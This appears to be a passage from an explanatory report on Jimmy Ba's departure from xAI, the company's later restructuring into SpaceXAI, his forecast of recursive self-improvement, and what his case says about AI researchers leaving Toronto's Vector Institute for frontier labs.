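Four co-founders left in the 21 months up to January 2026, and the other seven left in less than seven weeks, starting on 9 February. Exits this close together suggest a common cause, perhaps the merger, the reorganization or Musk's impatience with the models. Ba may also have had private reasons, but his departure doesn't need a separate explanation.

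The Next Web argues that xAI's trouble must have been organizational, since every co-founder chose to leave just as the company gained SpaceX's money and infrastructure. The trouble probably was organizational, but some co-founders may not have chosen to leave, given Musk's habit of demoting and firing people. Offers from rivals also gave even contented founders a reason to consider leaving. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years.

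Founders often leave AI companies, but not this quickly. xAI lost every founder but Musk in two years and eight months. OpenAI named eleven founders in 2015, and by August 2024 only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were left. The eight who had gone included Musk and Diederik Kingma, Ba's co-author on Adam. OpenAI's record suggests that a laboratory can lose most of its founders and stay at the frontier, but it had nearly nine years to replace them. Anthropic's seven founders were all still there at the start of 2026, five years after they started the company. They had worked together at OpenAI and left it together, whereas Musk assembled most of xAI's team from different employers, which may partly explain the difference.

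### From xAI to SpaceXAI

xAI began rebuilding with coding, where Musk had admitted it was behind. In March the company hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool. Musk also apologized to talented people xAI had turned down in earlier years, and said he and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications. Macrohard reportedly went on hold after Pohlen left, having led it for only a few weeks.

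DoNews reported that Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company in May and renamed it SpaceXAI. It also reported an arrangement to share the computing power of more than 220,000 GPUs with Anthropic, one of the competitors Musk was trying to catch. SpaceX went public in June. By then, Musk was the only xAI founder left, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

SpaceXAI and Cursor then built a model together. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that it was meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, about twice the company's valuation the previous November. In his first address to Cursor's staff, Musk reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries while xAI had "fallen behind". *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays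 this account, which five unnamed insiders gave The Information.

If that account is accurate, replacing the founders had not closed the gap five months after the last of them left. This is only weak evidence that the founders were not the main problem, because five months is a short time to rebuild a laboratory. According to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, the company also continued its cuts, laying off about 60 people, most of the group behind its image and video generator, Grok Imagine. The Information calls the unit the SpaceX Super Intelligence group, so the name may have changed again.

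### Has self-improvement gone live?

In his farewell post, Ba also predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live" within twelve months, that is, by about 10 February 2027. In such a loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, found that many leading researchers also thought AI would soon improve itself with little or no human help. One of them, Richard Socher, had just founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to make that happen, arguing that AI is code and can now write code.

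Whether Ba was right depends on what he meant by "go live". Engineers use the phrase when a system enters service, so he may have meant only that AI agents would be doing real work on their own successors, with people still in charge. If so, his forecast had probably come true by May. The Star reported that coding systems released late in 2025 by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had rapidly changed how Silicon Valley's engineers build, test and modify software. AI laboratories do much of their research by writing software, so these systems were very likely already helping to build their successors.

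Such help can be far from a loop that runs by itself, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Even if agents did half of all research work instantly and nobody had to check the results, people would still do the other half at their old speed, so research would go only twice as fast. If agents did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast, so the last tasks to be automated matter most.

In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means a system keeps improving itself without human involvement. Recursive Superintelligence wants to build such a system. When the company was raising money before its launch, The Decoder reported that the idea was still in the research phase and that nobody had tested it over long periods. The work may have progressed since then.

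A closed loop would need many contributions like the ones Ba is known for, one after another, and a reliable way to tell which ones worked. That is a lot to achieve by February 2027, so his forecast, taken strictly, will probably be wrong, although AI progress in 2026 has been very fast.

An intermediate reading is that the loop is live once each generation of models measurably speeds up work on the next. Outsiders would find this hard to establish, because human researchers with more computing power could produce the same speedup. Ba did not define his terms and hedged his prediction with "likely", so what happens by February is unlikely to show whether he was right.

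### What the co-founders did next

Several of Ba's former colleagues have started companies. Babuschkin raised $1.1 billion for River AI in August 2026. On 24 November Zhang, Dai and Kroiss announced Epochal, which is trying to teach AI to forecast events. Ba is not among its named founders. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhang put in $100 million of his own money.

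Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is designed for training AI forecasters. A model that learns from today's internet can find out how past events turned out, so it cannot practise predicting them. Time Portal lets an agent browse the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, on a computer whose clock and software match that date. Epochal had agents forecast 347 live questions from prediction markets, then replayed the same questions through Time Portal weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which is good evidence that the replay hides the outcome but does not show that the forecasts were accurate.

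Ba has had no publicly known company or job outside academia since leaving xAI. He may be working on something unannounced. Babuschkin raised River AI's money about a year after leaving, and Epochal appeared eight months after the last of its three founders left xAI. By early December 2026, Ba had been gone for just under ten months.

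## What does his move say about talent leaving Vector for frontier labs?

Ba's case shows that a frontier lab can hire a professor whom Canada was paying to stay, but not how often that happens. He went on leave instead of resigning, and other Vector professors who joined frontier labs have kept their university posts or returned to them.

### Ba's leave

Ba was already on leave from the university and Vector when xAI launched in July 2023. CIFAR listed his chair as on leave in December 2024, and Vector still listed him as on leave in September 2025.

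His position since leaving xAI is less clear. In March 2026 the University of Toronto's directory listed him as an associate professor. He had been an assistant professor in 2023, so the university apparently promoted him while he was away. In Canada that promotion usually comes with tenure, so he probably has a permanent job to return to. The directory does not show who is on leave, so he may already have returned. But it lists the same office for him and Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor who works on AI safety, so he was probably not using the office at the time.

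Ba was missing from the Vector Institute's list of people in June 2026 and from CIFAR's list of chairs in July. Both lists are incomplete, since Vector's omits Jin, whom CIFAR counts among Vector's chairs, and CIFAR's omits Hugo Larochelle, whose chair it had renewed in May. Still, both organizations listed Ba while he was at xAI but not afterwards. He probably no longer holds the chair or the Vector post, but still has his university post.

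Leave lets a professor try working at a company without giving up a secure job, and it gives the university some hope of getting the professor back. Universities attach conditions to it. The University of Waterloo's *Sabbatical application or request for leave of absence* makes approval depend partly on whether someone can cover the teaching, and Waterloo expects the professor to return for at least a year. Simon Fraser University's *General Information* on leaves includes a category for professors who take a salaried job elsewhere and requires a vice-president to approve any leave longer than 24 months. Toronto's rules may differ, but Ba was at xAI for about 31 months, which is long by either standard.

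The burden falls on the department and its students. A post that someone may reclaim is not vacant, and the University of Toronto's *Policy and Procedures on Academic Appointments* (2021) requires a faculty to get the provost's approval even to fill a vacant one. Supervision is harder to hand over than a lecture course. Michael Zhang, a final-year doctoral student, still named Ba as his supervisor in February 2026, two and a half years after xAI's launch. This doesn't show that Ba neglected him, since a supervisor can work remotely and a second professor can share the load. But Ba's students had to compete for his time with a company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

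### The Toronto group at xAI

Three members of xAI's founding team had close ties to Toronto: Ba, Guodong Zhang and Tony Wu. Only Ba is known to have been a professor there. Metz and McBride described Ba and Zhang as academics from the University of Toronto and counted Wu among the former Google employees. Ba and Zhang both listed a DeepMind internship on their CVs, so it is unclear whether Zhang joined xAI directly from the university or by way of DeepMind.

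By 2017, Wu was publishing with Ba and Roger Grosse, another Toronto professor, which fits EqualOcean's description of him as Ba's former student. Zhang wrote a 2018 paper with Grosse and David Duvenaud, also of Toronto, and later papers with Ba. This suggests that Zhang trained in Toronto too, though publication lists do not show who supervised whom.

Before xAI existed, Ba had written papers with four of his ten fellow co-founders (Wu, Zhang, Christian Szegedy and Greg Yang), according to the publication list on his website. Six people wrote one of those papers, a 2021 paper on mathematical reasoning. They included Ba, Wu and Szegedy, who later founded xAI with Musk, and Grosse, who went to Anthropic. Musk may have drawn his team from many employers, but some of its members already knew each other's work well.

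Ba moved to xAI from a professorship in Toronto, whereas Wu moved from a job at Google. If Canada lost Wu, it lost him before xAI was founded. Counting all three men as Toronto's losses to xAI would therefore overstate the evidence that professors were leaving.

### Other Vector professors

Duvenaud, a co-founder of Vector, joined Anthropic in June 2023, a month before xAI's launch. He led a team of five building evaluations for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, according to his CV, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*. The job ended in October 2024. Duvenaud calls it an "extended sabbatical" and now works in Toronto on AI governance and catastrophic risks.

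This is a clear case of return, although the University of Toronto's statistics department directory still listed him as on leave in April 2025, six months after he left Anthropic. He may have had leave remaining, or the page may have been out of date.

The Vector Institute's page on Roger Grosse listed him as on leave in April 2024, but Vector had removed that note by June 2026. In August 2026 he described himself on his website as both an associate professor at Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. At Anthropic he works on tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. He does not say how he divides his time between the two jobs.

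Vector's page for Grosse doesn't mention Anthropic, so a Vector page that lists no company is poor evidence that someone works only at a university. Vector's page for Daniel Roy, for example, shows no leave and no outside employer, but that doesn't rule out a job at a company.

CIFAR is more informative on this point because it lists outside affiliations. It lists Google DeepMind for Jeff Clune, a Vector faculty member at the University of British Columbia, and DeepMind for Chris Maddison, who is at Toronto. In an older case, Graham Taylor of the University of Guelph was a visiting faculty member at Google Brain in Montreal in 2018–2019, then Vector's research director from 2021 to 2023, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Graham Taylor*.

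None of these people is known to have left academia for good, partly because the evidence comes from faculty pages. Professors who resign eventually disappear from those pages, so a search mostly finds people who stayed or came back. Ba could still turn out to have left permanently, but the university's directory suggested otherwise in March.

### What the official figures count

*Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) has the latest figures. In May 2026, CIFAR and the government appointed or renewed 42 chairs, bringing the total to 143. Five of the 42 were at Vector (two new nominations and three renewals), and three-quarters were at Amii, the institute in Edmonton. Vector's small share doesn't show that it was losing people, because chairs usually run for five years, so the number up for renewal depends on when earlier terms began.

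Two of Vector's three renewals went to Clune and Duvenaud. Duvenaud had spent about sixteen months of his first five-year term at Anthropic. CIFAR still gave him another $750,000, so it evidently does not treat time at a frontier lab as disloyalty.

CIFAR describes the programme as having "recruited and retained" more than 140 researchers, but that figure is a count of current chairs. Calculating a retention rate would also require the number of people who had ever held a chair, and how many of them had resigned, gone on long leave or reduced their hours. If CIFAR replaced every departing chair, the total would not change.

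Of the 26 Vector-affiliated chairs between Kelsey Allen and Colin Raffel in CIFAR's alphabetical list, three (Clune, Grosse and Maddison), or about 12 percent, are also affiliated with Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is a rough count of current company ties. Some of the affiliations may be old, as CIFAR still links one Montreal researcher to Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023. The count also excludes Ba, because it covers only people who still have chairs.

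Vector's own numbers are hard to interpret too. Its June 2026 list had more than 50 faculty members. In a 2025 social media post, Vector announced that it had "elevated 13 researchers to Faculty Member status". The wording suggests that most of them already had some connection with Vector, so the faculty could grow this way without anyone moving to Toronto.

Davidson says of graduates only that more than 250 graduate students finish each year across the three national institutes and that "many" continue in academia or industry. Industry could mean a Canadian company, a foreign lab's Toronto office or a job in San Francisco. Graduates probably matter more than professors to the argument about brain drain because there are so many more of them.

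In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the federal government that "an unprecedented global war for AI talent is underway", according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. The Logic reports that CIFAR warned the same month that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more people. These organizations know the market well, but they were also asking for money. The government has since paid for the May round, and funding for the existing chairs runs until at least March 2027.

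They had reason to worry about pay. Duvenaud's renewal comes to C$150,000 a year if it lasts five years, and it funds research, not salary. The whole May round cost less than a tenth of the $300 million that Meta reportedly offered some leading researchers over four years. Those offers were exceptional, and they don't show what an ordinary researcher earns at a frontier lab or what xAI paid Ba.

The gap in computing power is about as large. A Dreamer agent trained on a single GPU, while Grok 3 reportedly trained on more than 100,000. Access to that much computing power may attract someone who studies how to train neural networks as much as the money does, though Ba is not known to have given it as his reason for going.

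### Brain drain or exchange?

People who worry about a brain drain argue that Canadians pay to train researchers whom foreign companies then hire. Ba fits this description well, since a public university trained him and xAI then used his best-known papers to advertise its team. But he was also a professor in Canada for about five years, and anyone, including Canadian companies, could use those papers for free.

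Some money also comes back from companies. The Logic (2025) reported that Toronto was recruiting an AI researcher for a new chair named after Geoffrey Hinton, with a $20 million budget, half of it from Google. Such a donation can bring in a new research group, but it does little for a student whose supervisor has left for a company. It may also help Google hire from the university later.

Critics also fear that universities lose independent safety researchers. This concern applies more to Grosse and Duvenaud, who went to Anthropic to work on safety, than to Ba, who was known mainly for making neural networks train better. Even honest people cannot be fully independent judges of a company that employs them. Duvenaud has since regained most of that independence. In 2025 he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans could lose their influence little by little as machines replace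 them in most roles, even if no AI seizes power. Grosse is less independent because he still works for Anthropic, although he also has a university post.

Toronto is also gaining safety researchers, including Jin and Tim Rudner, one of Vector's two new chair nominees. Rudner's Trinity College, Cambridge profile, *Tim G. J. Rudner*, lists AI safety and governance among his interests. Newer professors can replace some of the lost teaching fairly soon, but building a research group takes years.

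The opposing argument is that people who go to companies bring useful experience back, and Duvenaud is the best example. After Anthropic, he lectured in Toronto on testing language models for dangerous capabilities. The University of Toronto's announcement, *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals*, notes that he sits on a federal advisory group on AI safety. He also had access to evidence that few academics could get. A 2026 paper he co-wrote examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe risks of disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. But such access depends on the company's cooperation, and a critic it disliked might not get it.

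Taylor's later job as research director also fits this argument, as does a case at Mila, the Montreal institute. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director* that Larochelle would lead its research. Ba's case offers little support so far, because he was away for longer, xAI published little about how it built Grok, and he is not known to have resumed teaching.

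Researchers who move to frontier labs sometimes argue that safety work can do the most good there. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal, gave this reason for joining OpenAI (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). The argument is reasonable for work that needs a lab's unreleased models or private data, but much weaker for research on regulation or the labs' own conduct.

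Working at a lab also doesn't guarantee influence over its safety. Ba reportedly led safety at xAI, yet its risk framework was late and lenient. Duvenaud's job at Anthropic was more promising in this respect because his team was building tests that the company had publicly committed to.

### From one case to a rate

Ba's departure is famous because of his work on the Adam optimizer and Musk's role in xAI. Duvenaud left within weeks of him and later came back, but far fewer people heard about it. People who judge the scale of the problem by news coverage will therefore overestimate how many professors leave and underestimate how many return.

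A fair estimate would start with a group chosen before anyone knew who would leave, such as the ten researchers, Ba among them, whom Vector announced in October 2017. Someone would have to find out what each of them did afterwards, and count leave, joint appointments and resignations separately. The date of the count would also matter, since in a similar study of Vector's founding members, Duvenaud would have counted as a loss in 2023 and a success two years later.

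Ten people would still be too few to estimate how often Vector faculty leave for frontier labs. If one of the ten had left for one, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. That result would be consistent with Vector losing almost none of its faculty or nearly half of them.
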